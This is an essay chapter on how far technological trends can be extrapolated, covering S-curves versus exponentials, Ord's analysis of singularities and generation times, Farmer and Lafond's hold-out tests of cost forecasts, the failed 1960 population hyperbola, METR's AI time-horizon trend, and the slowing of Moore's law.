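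Modis gets this figure from two limits. An S-curve differs from the exponential it started out as by 15 per cent when it has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, and he thinks nobody could confuse the two after that. So a process that still looks exponential has reached at most 13 per cent of its ceiling and has at least a sevenfold increase ahead. He bases the other limit on an analogy with living things. A seedling less than a tenth as tall as the full-grown tree can easily be eaten by rabbits or trampled, and he concludes that no growth process can seriously affect society before it reaches about 10 per cent of its final size. A process that already affects society seriously can therefore grow only about tenfold more.

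The 13 per cent limit does not support the claim that little growth remains, because it is a minimum and a ceiling a trillion times higher would also satisfy it.

Modis's own treatment of Moore's law contradicts the seedling rule. In 2012 he allowed for at most three more doublings of the transistor count, a ceiling of eight times the count at the time. He also accepted that the count had doubled every two years since the early 1970s. By these figures, a chip in 1995 had less than 0.05 per cent of the transistors that his ceiling permits. But he dates the Internet, one of his 28 turning points in the history of the universe, to 1995, and the Internet ran on those chips. A technology affects people through what it can already do, even if that is a small fraction of what it will do later.

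His other examples depend on hindsight. He places the knee of American oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all the horses, and finds that cumulative production had by then reached 7 per cent of its final total, which gives his upper figure, a factor of 14. But he could calculate the 7 per cent only because later decades of data show the curve bending. By his own account, an exponential fits the figures up to 1951 about as well as an S-curve, so nobody in the 1930s could have worked out the ceiling from the data. Some of his ceilings have also turned out too low. He put the limit for internet use in the United States at 72 per cent of the population, and more than nine in ten Americans now use it.

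A low ceiling remains possible. A process that started with a doubling time of two years and has just reached 13 per cent of its ceiling will pass its inflection point in five or six years, and this is hard to foresee from the chart alone. That difficulty doesn't make a low ceiling more likely than a high one.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complains that Modis refuted a claim he never made. Moore's law is only one S-curve in his chain, and he expects it to end. He claims that price-performance, measured in calculations per second per constant dollar, has grown exponentially for well over a century, through five technologies. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he adds that the chain of S-curves becomes visible as people plot more machines.

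Kurzweil also estimates a ceiling from the matter and energy needed to compute, store or transmit a bit, and concludes that price-performance can still improve "trillions fold". If computing doubles every two years, a ceiling a trillion times higher puts the inflection point 80 years away, whereas Modis's factor of ten puts it about six years away. Kurzweil at least argues from physics, but a physical limit shows only how far computing could go, and engineers may get stuck long before that.

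Kurzweil's reply also narrows his claim to information technologies, which he says makes GDP, population and nuclear power irrelevant to it. This excludes many of Modis's examples, but Kurzweil had charted American GDP as an exponential in his book, and the route to wish fulfilment needs more than information technology.

Even for computing, the chain has to meet demanding conditions. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, write a chain of this kind as a sum:

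*A*(*t*) = *a*₀ + Σ *a*ᵢ / (1 + exp(−(*t* − *m*ᵢ)/*w*ᵢ))

Technology *i* contributes at most *a*ᵢ, grows fastest at the date *m*ᵢ, and takes longer to mature the larger *w*ᵢ is. For the total to grow exponentially, the ceilings *a*ᵢ must grow exponentially too. With five technologies in a century, a new one arrives about every 20 years, so each would need a ceiling about 1,000 times higher than the last to keep up a two-year doubling time. If each added only as much as the one before, the total would grow linearly.

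The successors also have to arrive on time. If a new technology with a thousandfold higher ceiling came every 30 years, the average doubling time would be three years and the fifty doublings would take 150 years. If one failed to come, growth would stop at the previous technology's ceiling. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, and then stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had the economic or political will to develop the next kind. Modis expects something similar in computing because he thinks people will stop wanting more of it, as they stopped wanting faster cars.

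Kurzweil counts at least four successful handovers in the history of computing. A century of two-year doublings would need about five more. Someone who began with no opinion about how often handovers succeed, and then saw four out of four, should put the chance that the next five all succeed at one half. (The general rule is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) for *m* more successes after *n*.) The chance of one more success is five in six, so the record is reasonable evidence for a forecast of one more handover, but far too little to show that the whole chain is inevitable.

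Jin and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their formula. They fitted it to yearly counts of well-known AI systems and found that the present wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040, unless a fundamental innovation arrived. The forecast depends on that exception, because a sum fitted to past data includes only the technologies that have already appeared and so always levels off. The same formula fitted to the data of 1955 would have shown computing levelling off with the vacuum tube. In addition, counts of systems and papers measure how busy researchers are, not what the systems can do.

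Modis also objects that the small S-curves in the chain line up along a larger one, which eventually reaches its own ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italians built their railways in three waves. He expects the lulls between waves to last about as long as the periods of rapid growth, and in 2012 he forecast a lull of about 20 years for microchips. His examples do fit the pattern, but their limits came from outside the curve, from the fixed number of stable elements and the size of Italy. Computing must have an outer limit too, but the spacing of past waves doesn't show where it is.

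### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil describes the chain as producing not just an unbroken exponential but a second level of growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Ord shows that growth of this kind does not have to end in a mathematical singularity, although many people assume it must. It does under the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ, where every *r* above 1 leads to a singularity.

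He replaces *kA*ʳ with any function *f*(*A*). The time that it takes to gain a small amount d*A* is d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time from the starting level to infinity is the sum of all these steps:

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, there is a singularity at *t*\*. The total is finite for *f*(*A*) = *A*² but infinite for *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*. In the second case *A* still outgrows every exponential, because its logarithm grows exponentially. This kind of growth could occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number because they learned a little from one another. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the technological singularity, had preferred this formula in 2003. Kurzweil reasoned that a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge, so he doesn't expect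 a mathematical singularity.

If improvement is continuous, these cases cover only a narrow range, since even *A* to the power 1.001 is enough for a singularity. The range becomes much wider if the model has improvement come in rounds, as it must when a machine has to exist before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and compares it to the delay when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each louder sound has to reach the microphone before it can be amplified again.

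If every round takes the same time, there can be no singularity, however much each round achieves, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, adding the square of the current capability in each round gives a very steep curve that is finite at every date, although the same rule in continuous time would give a hyperbola. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to two years, but the total for rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, the gain per round hardly matters, and adding one unit each time is sufficient.

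Measuring the doubling time does not replace measuring the generation time. Felten of Princeton CITP had noted that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to fall to zero. Ord's result is stricter, because ever larger gains in rounds of fixed length also push the doubling time towards zero but never produce a singularity.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed this case in 1985. Suppose AIs take over the work of keeping Moore's law going, and each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed at which they work. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. For the twentieth doubling, the AIs would have to design, build and start running a new generation of machines in two minutes. Nobody can build a chip factory in that time, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get close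 to zero. His examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print the finest chips, to months for a better way of training models, to seconds for a change to the software around a model. The fastest improvements change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out soon if the rest stays the same.

A minimum generation time prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but may leave most of the speed. If Solomonoff's rounds shorten as before until they reach one month and then stay at that length, fifty doublings take seven and a half years instead of four. With a one-year minimum they take 51 years, and without any feedback they take a century. None of these futures contains a singularity, but the differences between them would matter a great deal to anyone planning ahead. Ord makes a similar point about a plain tenfold speed-up, which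 would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

A formula that must eventually fail can still be worth using. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. They expect the formula to hold for a while and then fail, as an exponential does when growth levels off into an S-curve. A hyperbola can rise a great deal in very little time. If Solomonoff's formula held until computers were a million times faster, it would be correct for all but the last two minutes of its four years. The objection that the formula predicts something impossible is therefore true but weak. It is more useful to ask how high the curve gets before something stops it.

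Ord guesses that an explosion would happen in several phases. Human research would first drive ordinary exponential growth. As AI did more of the work, generation times would shrink and growth would become faster than exponential. Once generation times could shrink no further, growth would settle into a new, much steeper exponential, which would finally bend into an S-curve. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord thought that AI systems improving their successors would probably not set off such an explosion, though they might.

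We could not tell from the early part of the process whether a singularity lies ahead. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. This is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e raised to 0.05*t*², which is finite at every date. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole of *f*(*A*) and on how far generation times can fall, and we could not determine either from a short stretch of data. For that reason, Ord suggests that AI companies should report their generation times.

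### The choice of scale

The same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten used chess as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Over more than 30 years computing power grew exponentially, but the strength of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line on the Elo scale. A lead of 100 points on that scale means winning 64 per cent of the time. If progress in designing machines likewise depends only on the logarithm of intelligence, growth will be barely faster than linear. Ord answers that the Elo scale is itself logarithmic. Every extra 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so by that measure chess programs improved exponentially. Felten may still be right about diminishing returns, but a straight line of Elo scores cannot establish it.

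Some changes of scale remove a singularity, but switching to a logarithmic scale never does, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. The research organisation METR tracks the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord compares this with the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a system became perfectly reliable at the kind of tasks METR uses, its time horizon would go to infinity, but its success rate on them would only reach 100 per cent. The system could still be worse than a person at learning from few examples, or at anything else the tasks leave out.

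## Testing a curve on data it was not fitted to

Several curves can fit the same history almost equally well, so a close fit is weak evidence about what comes next. A hold-out test provides stronger evidence from the same data. The forecaster fits the curve to the early data only, extends it, and compares it with the later data. Adding an adjustable number to the curve improves its predictions of the later data only if that number captures something real.

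A forecaster who has already seen the whole record can easily spoil the test, even without intending to cheat, by choosing the series, cut-off date or type of curve that gives a good result. The safest hold-out data are those that did not exist when the forecast was published. Passing the test also means little if a much simpler forecast would have passed.

### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether trends like Moore's law hold up outside the data used to fit them. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They treated each cost as a random walk with drift:

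*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* (the drift) is the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock. If we instead fitted a straight line to the logarithms, we would expect the cost to return to the trend soon after an unusually expensive year. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate and the cost has no tendency to return to an earlier trend line.

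Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past years, using only the data available up to each year. They averaged the last five yearly changes in a technology's cost, extended that average up to 20 years ahead, and compared the result with what happened. They did this from every possible starting year for every technology, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

They also worked out how large the errors should be. For a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is roughly

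*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that does more damage the longer the forecast runs. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. At 20 years, with only five past changes to go on, misjudged drift accounts for 80 per cent of the expected squared error.

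The real errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond added one number to describe this, and the match became good at almost every horizon. They chose the number to fit the errors, so the improved match is not a hold-out result. It could still easily have failed, because a single number had to work for twenty horizons and dozens of technologies.

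This is good evidence against the objection that nobody can extrapolate technological trends. A very simple rule gives useful forecasts of cost for a decade or two ahead, and a fair idea of how wrong they may be.

Farmer and Lafond's study gives much less support to the claim that technology as a whole behaves like computing. Of the 53 technologies, 48 became cheaper by less than 12 per cent a year. The five exceptions were transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Transistor prices fell by about 39 per cent a year, but the price of American milk fell by only 2 per cent. The sample also favours successful technologies, because Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to drop the 13 that showed no clear improvement. These included nuclear power, which became more expensive and which a forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave out.

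The result may also not hold for quantities other than cost. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar power and found that it could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027, though they warned that production seems more likely than cost to drift away from an exponential. The extrapolation will be far too high, because solar supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Farmer and Lafond contrasted their extrapolation with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels would supply 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. That figure now looks too low, since solar's share roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024 and would reach 16 per cent with a little more than one further doubling.

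### From ten years to a hundred

The transistor series shows the effect of using the formula far beyond the range of the tests. It has 38 yearly prices, so *m* is 37. The drift is −0.50, which halves the price about every 17 months, and *K* is 0.24. The table gives the number of transistors that a fixed sum would buy, as a multiple of the number at the end of the series. Its range includes the correction for runs of good and bad years and covers two standard deviations either side, or about 95 per cent of outcomes if the model is right.

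| Years ahead | Central forecast | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 50 | 72 billion | 58 million | 89 trillion |
| 100 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 100 at ten years, which is wide but still useful to a planner, and by a factor of nearly 100 billion at a hundred years.

Yet the hundred-year range is, if anything, far too narrow. Its lower end is about 54 doublings, more than the fifty needed to reach Bradbury's Matrioshka brain. Total computing and transistors per dollar aren't directly comparable, but someone who took the table literally would conclude that a century of such progress is almost certain, and that even the pessimistic case is enough to get from chips to star-sized computers.

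The formula gives this answer because it has only two sources of error, future shocks and a misjudged drift, and assumes that the true drift never changes. It does not allow for physical limits or for the possibility that the industry stops improving its product. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break. Several broke within their data, and the errors they measured include the effects of those breaks. They found that the breaks were not large or common enough to ruin forecasts, but this finding applies only to the horizons they could test.

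The main tests only cover forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond repeated them with forecasts up to 73 years ahead and got similar results, but very few technologies have records that long. Apart from American milk prices, the longest records cover 40 years, which allows forecasts no more than 34 years ahead, so all the longer forecasts are for milk.

A small risk that hardly shows up over 20 years can make most 100-year forecasts wrong. If a trend has a 10 per cent chance of stopping for good in each decade, it has about a four in five chance of lasting 20 years but only about a one in three chance of lasting 100. In the tests, progress at horizons beyond 11 years already tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though the data at those horizons were thin. Assuming a constant drift could also underestimate progress, since studies of computing over longer periods have found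 faster-than-exponential improvement.

Two rules can also pass the same hold-out test yet give different forecasts for the distant future. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran similar tests on 51 products and technologies. They compared the plain exponential with Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two performed about equally well because cumulative production of most of the products had grown exponentially, which makes the two rules equivalent.

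Wright's law and a plain exponential give different forecasts when production stops growing. If factories make the same number of units every year, cumulative production still rises, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Cost then falls more and more slowly under Wright's law, but keeps falling at the old rate under the exponential. A forecast for the next century depends heavily on which rule is right, and we can't tell which from decades of data in which production grew steadily.

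### Infinity on a Friday

A famous forecast from 1960 had a much longer record behind it, and its final date has now passed. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They fitted a hyperbola:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

Here *N* is the population and *t* is the year. The population becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was partly a joke, since the fit left an uncertainty of five and a half years either way. The curve fitted the estimates well, with a typical gap of about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years.

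Von Foerster and his two colleagues also had a reason to expect a hyperbola. Animals in a crowded space compete, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three supposed that a larger population would be better at protecting and feeding itself. In their fit, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population, so each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the final date.

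They argued that, with the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This resembles a series of hold-out tests, but the "right" answer in each case was the date from the 1960 fit. The exercise showed that earlier data led to roughly the same curve, but not that the population would stay on it.

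The table tests the formula against later population figures, using the United Nations' current estimates, in billions. For comparison, it also includes a simple exponential that starts from the actual population in 1960 and grows at 1.9 per cent a year, the average rate during the 1950s.

| Year | Hyperbola of 1960 | Exponential at 1.9 per cent | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
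| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 10.6 | 8.3 |

The hyperbola did well for three decades. World population stayed above its predictions until the mid-1990s. Medicine and better food supplies were cutting death rates quickly in poorer countries while birth rates there remained high, so the population grew faster in the 1960s than the formula predicted. But the exponential did at least as well over the same period. The hyperbola rises by only 80 per cent between 1960 and 1990, which an ordinary exponential can match, and more than fivefold in the next thirty years. Its success up to 1990 was therefore no evidence for the faster-than-exponential growth that made it famous.

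Checking the growth rate would have exposed the problem much earlier. The formula implies growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.9 per cent in the mid-1970s, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then declined. It fell below the formula's rate in the second half of the 1970s, well over a decade before the population itself fell below the curve. A total includes all past growth, so it can stay close to a forecast long after the process behind the forecast has changed. The same is true of installed computing power and anything else that accumulates.

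The forecast failed because people had fewer children. The average woman had about five in the early 1960s and has a little over two now. The 1960 paper had assumed that a larger and more capable population would keep growing faster. The larger population did become more capable, but people who were richer, better educated and able to use contraception chose smaller families. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to cut the average family to just over two children, which they said was needed to stop growth. The world has come close to that figure, mostly without the central control system they had in mind.

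On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and its population was growing by less than 1 per cent a year. Even with the final date moved to the far end of the stated margin of error, in 2032, and the other constants unchanged, the curve would put the population at about 33 billion now. The curve is also wrong when extended backwards, giving a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than the Big Bang.

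### METR's trend and a rival S-curve

Sceptics' curves can fail in the same way, as a recent dispute about METR's time horizons shows. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). It timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then found each system's horizon by fitting a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

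In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. The S-curve fitted the figures much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. The researchers acknowledged that they had no later data to hold out for testing. They aimed to show that a plateau was as plausible as continued exponential growth, not to offer a firm forecast.

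The comparison of errors makes the S-curve look better than it is. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for an old system and a new one. The S-curve is fitted by minimising errors in the horizon itself, so systems with horizons of a few seconds or minutes hardly count and the last few systems almost entirely determine the fit.

The paper doesn't give the curve's ceiling, but readers can easily estimate it from the inflection point, where an S-curve is at half its ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, lists METR's scores for leading systems from around that date. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes. Doubling these gives a ceiling of between three and four hours.

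The ceiling needs adjusting before it can be compared with later results, because METR changed its tasks. METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its horizon as three hours on the new set. If the ceiling rises in the same proportion, it becomes four to five hours.

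Systems had already passed it. In Lee's figures, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, has a time horizon of about six hours. According to the log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added that system on 4 February, five days before the date on the paper with the S-curve. On 20 February it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

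In November METR published results from a new set with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is roughly 40 hours, eight to ten times the adjusted ceiling.

The exponential needs the same scrutiny. The next table starts from GPT-5's three-hour time horizon in August 2025 and projects it forward using two different doubling times. The first is seven months, from METR's first paper. The second is four months, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's earlier chart. The four-month rate fits the more recent systems better than it fits the whole record since 2019.

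| Forecast, in hours | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve, at most | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Doubling every seven months | 5 | 13 |
| Doubling every four months | 8 | 40 |
| METR's result | 12 | about 40 |

The S-curve did worst. The seven-month exponential, which used METR's original headline rate, was also wrong, underestimating the November result by a factor of three. The four-month exponential did very well, but it is easy to choose the better of two rates after seeing the results. People who expected exponential growth were right about the general shape, even if they used the wrong rate.

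These comparisons are rough because the measurements are noisy. The 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR needs tasks hard enough for a system to fail, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest available. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The noise makes it hard to tell a four-month doubling time from a three-month one in early 2026. It is a much weaker defence of the S-curve, because even the bottom of the range is at or above the curve's adjusted ceiling.

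METR had already warned that S-curves fitted to early data can have "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. In this case, the curve with the smallest error on past data had a ceiling that proved wrong almost immediately.

Ge and his co-authors also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its ability to reason step by step. They put the inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. As in Kurzweil's chain, one curve takes off as the other flattens, so the model's forecasts stayed close to METR's old exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. Actual horizons had pulled away from both well before then.

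The model's plateau, like the forecast by Jin and colleagues, depends on there being no new breakthrough. A defender could say, perhaps correctly, that one must have occurred in 2026. But unless someone says beforehand what counts as a breakthrough, no result could count against the model. Enthusiasts have the same problem when they predict that some new technology will always arrive in time.

### What an hour means on METR's scale

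A forecast can pass a hold-out test even if its unit doesn't mean quite what people think. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), two statisticians at Berkeley reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship between task length and difficulty, and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes a few minutes. Outside that range, METR's assumption is close to correct.

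Equal steps on the chart can therefore represent unequal amounts of progress. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction matters most for systems of the GPT-4 generation, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also used a hold-out test, but they held out tasks instead of dates. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted their models to four of the groups and predicted success on the fifth, then repeated this for each group in turn. Their estimates beat a version of METR's method on all twelve of their scores. This is good evidence that their models measure the systems more accurately, but it isn't evidence about the future, because the models don't use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian also say that they are not challenging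 the exponential growth. Their results don't support the S-curve either, because its ceiling lies in the range of hours, where METR's scale holds up well.

They also gave each system a general ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. When stretched and shifted to match METR's units, these scores are almost the same as METR's horizons. So the chart may be a better record of how the systems compare with one another than of how many hours of human work they can do.

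The scale is least reliable for very long tasks, where forecasters most want to use it. METR's 228 tasks go up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the step in difficulty from 30 hours to 300 is the same as the step from 3 to 30. The relationship between length and difficulty could flatten again, in which case horizons would rise quickly without much real improvement. It could also steepen, which would make progress look slower than it was.

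Another question is which work the tasks represent. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled a paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Most of METR's earlier tasks had answers that a program could check. The November update added some that call for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that AI systems did much worse on them. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

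Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that the company's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. This is the right sort of test because the extrapolations came before the data. It covers only a few months at one company, though, and performance on this messier work still improved. It does show that a trend can hold on the tasks it was fitted to but fail on the work people care about, so each needs a separate test.

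### Putting a date and a height on a plateau

Predicting that a trend will soon flatten is also an extrapolation, though it can seem more cautious than extending the trend. It assumes a ceiling instead of a growth rate. A sceptic who predicts a plateau should state its height, its date and a margin of error, just as an enthusiast should state a doubling time.

If horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, a predicted ceiling at twice today's level will prove clearly right or wrong within a year. Horizons would take about three years to reach a ceiling a thousand times today's level, so quick failures like that of the S-curve of February 2026 are not evidence against high ceilings.

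METR's record is also less than eight years long. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a misjudged trend is a bigger risk than future shocks when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record is long, even though the formula assumes that the trend never changes.

The trend may continue after it becomes impractical to measure. A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase a year, which would turn 40 hours into 4,000 in two years. That is about two years of full-time work for one person. METR would have to start timing people on tasks that long now and wait two years for the first results, or rely on experts' guesses of how long the work would take.

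## Finding what keeps a computing trend going

A hold-out test can show that a trend has continued but not why, so it can't show when the cause is about to run out. The argument's third premise, that the causes will last or new ones will replace them, therefore needs its own check. In computing, progress has come from smaller transistors, which took more and more researchers and money to make. Many enthusiasts now expect AI to do the research.

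### Smaller transistors

In *The End of Moore's Law* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains why chips could shrink so far when most things, such as a gallon of milk, can't. A transistor only has to distinguish yes from no, and a small electrical signal does that as well as a large one. Brooks compares the signal to a pile of sand on a table. Even after someone removes half the sand, and then half of what remains, anyone can see whether there is a pile.

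Geometry also helps. If engineers shrink a component to 71 per cent of its length and width, twice as many fit in the same area. After 25 such steps, the equipment has to make components about 5,800 times narrower, but a chip of the same size holds 33 million times as many.

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster without making the chip any hotter. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers reduce a transistor's size and voltage together. The heat it gives off is proportional to

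capacitance × voltage² × switching speed

where capacitance is the charge it stores per volt. If size and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, so does the capacitance, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its heat is then 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half the old amount. Since twice as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip runs no hotter but does almost three times as much work.

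This rule, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors built for very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so engineers could not lower the voltage much further. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors and speeding them up by the same amounts as before doubles the heat from each square millimetre, so manufacturers largely stopped raising speeds. Intel's processors had gone from 0.74 megahertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 5,000-fold increase, and their top speed has not doubled since. A chart of transistor counts shows no break then, although one of the main benefits of adding transistors had disappeared.

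Chip designers responded by putting several processors on one chip. Brooks notes that this kept up the total number of operations per second, but a simple program ran no faster, because nobody can just spread it over several processors. Graphics processors took the idea further, using thousands of small units to do similar arithmetic at once. They work extremely well for the neural networks behind modern AI, but poorly for many other programs. Brooks saw "a bit of a sleight of hand" in an updated version of Kurzweil's price-performance chart, which switched from general-purpose machines to graphics processors for its last two points.

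That criticism is fair if the chart is meant to describe computing in general, but much weaker if the question is how much AI a fixed sum buys. Brooks also expected the end of Moore's law to free chip designers to try unusual designs. They had little reason to try them while ordinary chips kept doubling, because ordinary chips overtook every unusual design within a few years. Specialised AI chips have since flourished, which gives some support to Kurzweil's view that new technologies take over as old ones slow.

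However, some of the gains from specialisation can happen only once. AI chips have become faster partly by using less precise numbers, going from 32 bits per number to 16, 8 and in some cases 4. Four bits can be halved only twice more, to a single bit. A chart that combines these gains with those from smaller transistors looks smooth, even though the two differ greatly in how much further they can go.

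In 2017, Brooks thought chip features were close to the limit of how small they could get, since 5-nanometre features would be only about 20 silicon atoms wide. The industry has since moved past its "5-nanometre" generation to "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre" ones. Brooks had treated such labels as measurements, but they no longer describe the size of any part of the chip. The finest wiring still repeats at intervals of more than 20 nanometres.

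Density has kept rising, though much more slowly. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. By its own figures, a typical chip made this way is about 15 per cent denser than one made on the process it introduced two years earlier. Moore's law would predict a 100 per cent increase. Nvidia's AI chips show the same slowdown over a longer period. The A100 of 2020 had 54 billion transistors. The Blackwell of 2024 joins two large chips in one package, each with 104 billion, so the number of transistors on a single chip took about four years to double. The package's total of 208 billion matches Moore's rate almost exactly, but only because it combines two chips.

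Price-performance has done better than density. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 30 per cent a year, doubling every two years and eight months. Fifty doublings at that rate would take about 130 years. Price-performance can also fall. Demand from AI data centres more than doubled the price of ordinary memory chips between mid-2025 and early 2026, so the same money bought less memory than a year before.

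### A law that became a schedule

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann points out in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that Moore's law predicted the development of chips so well in part because it also shaped that development. The industry adopted the law as a road map and spent enormous sums to keep up with it.

Brooks describes how this worked for memory chips. Every manufacturer knew when computer makers would expect the next size, which usually held four times as much, and had samples ready by then. Computer makers designed machines around chips that didn't exist yet. A company that fell behind lost its customers, and one that got far ahead spent heavily on a chip that few machines could use. The manufacturers also reached a consensus on when the schedule should slow down a little.

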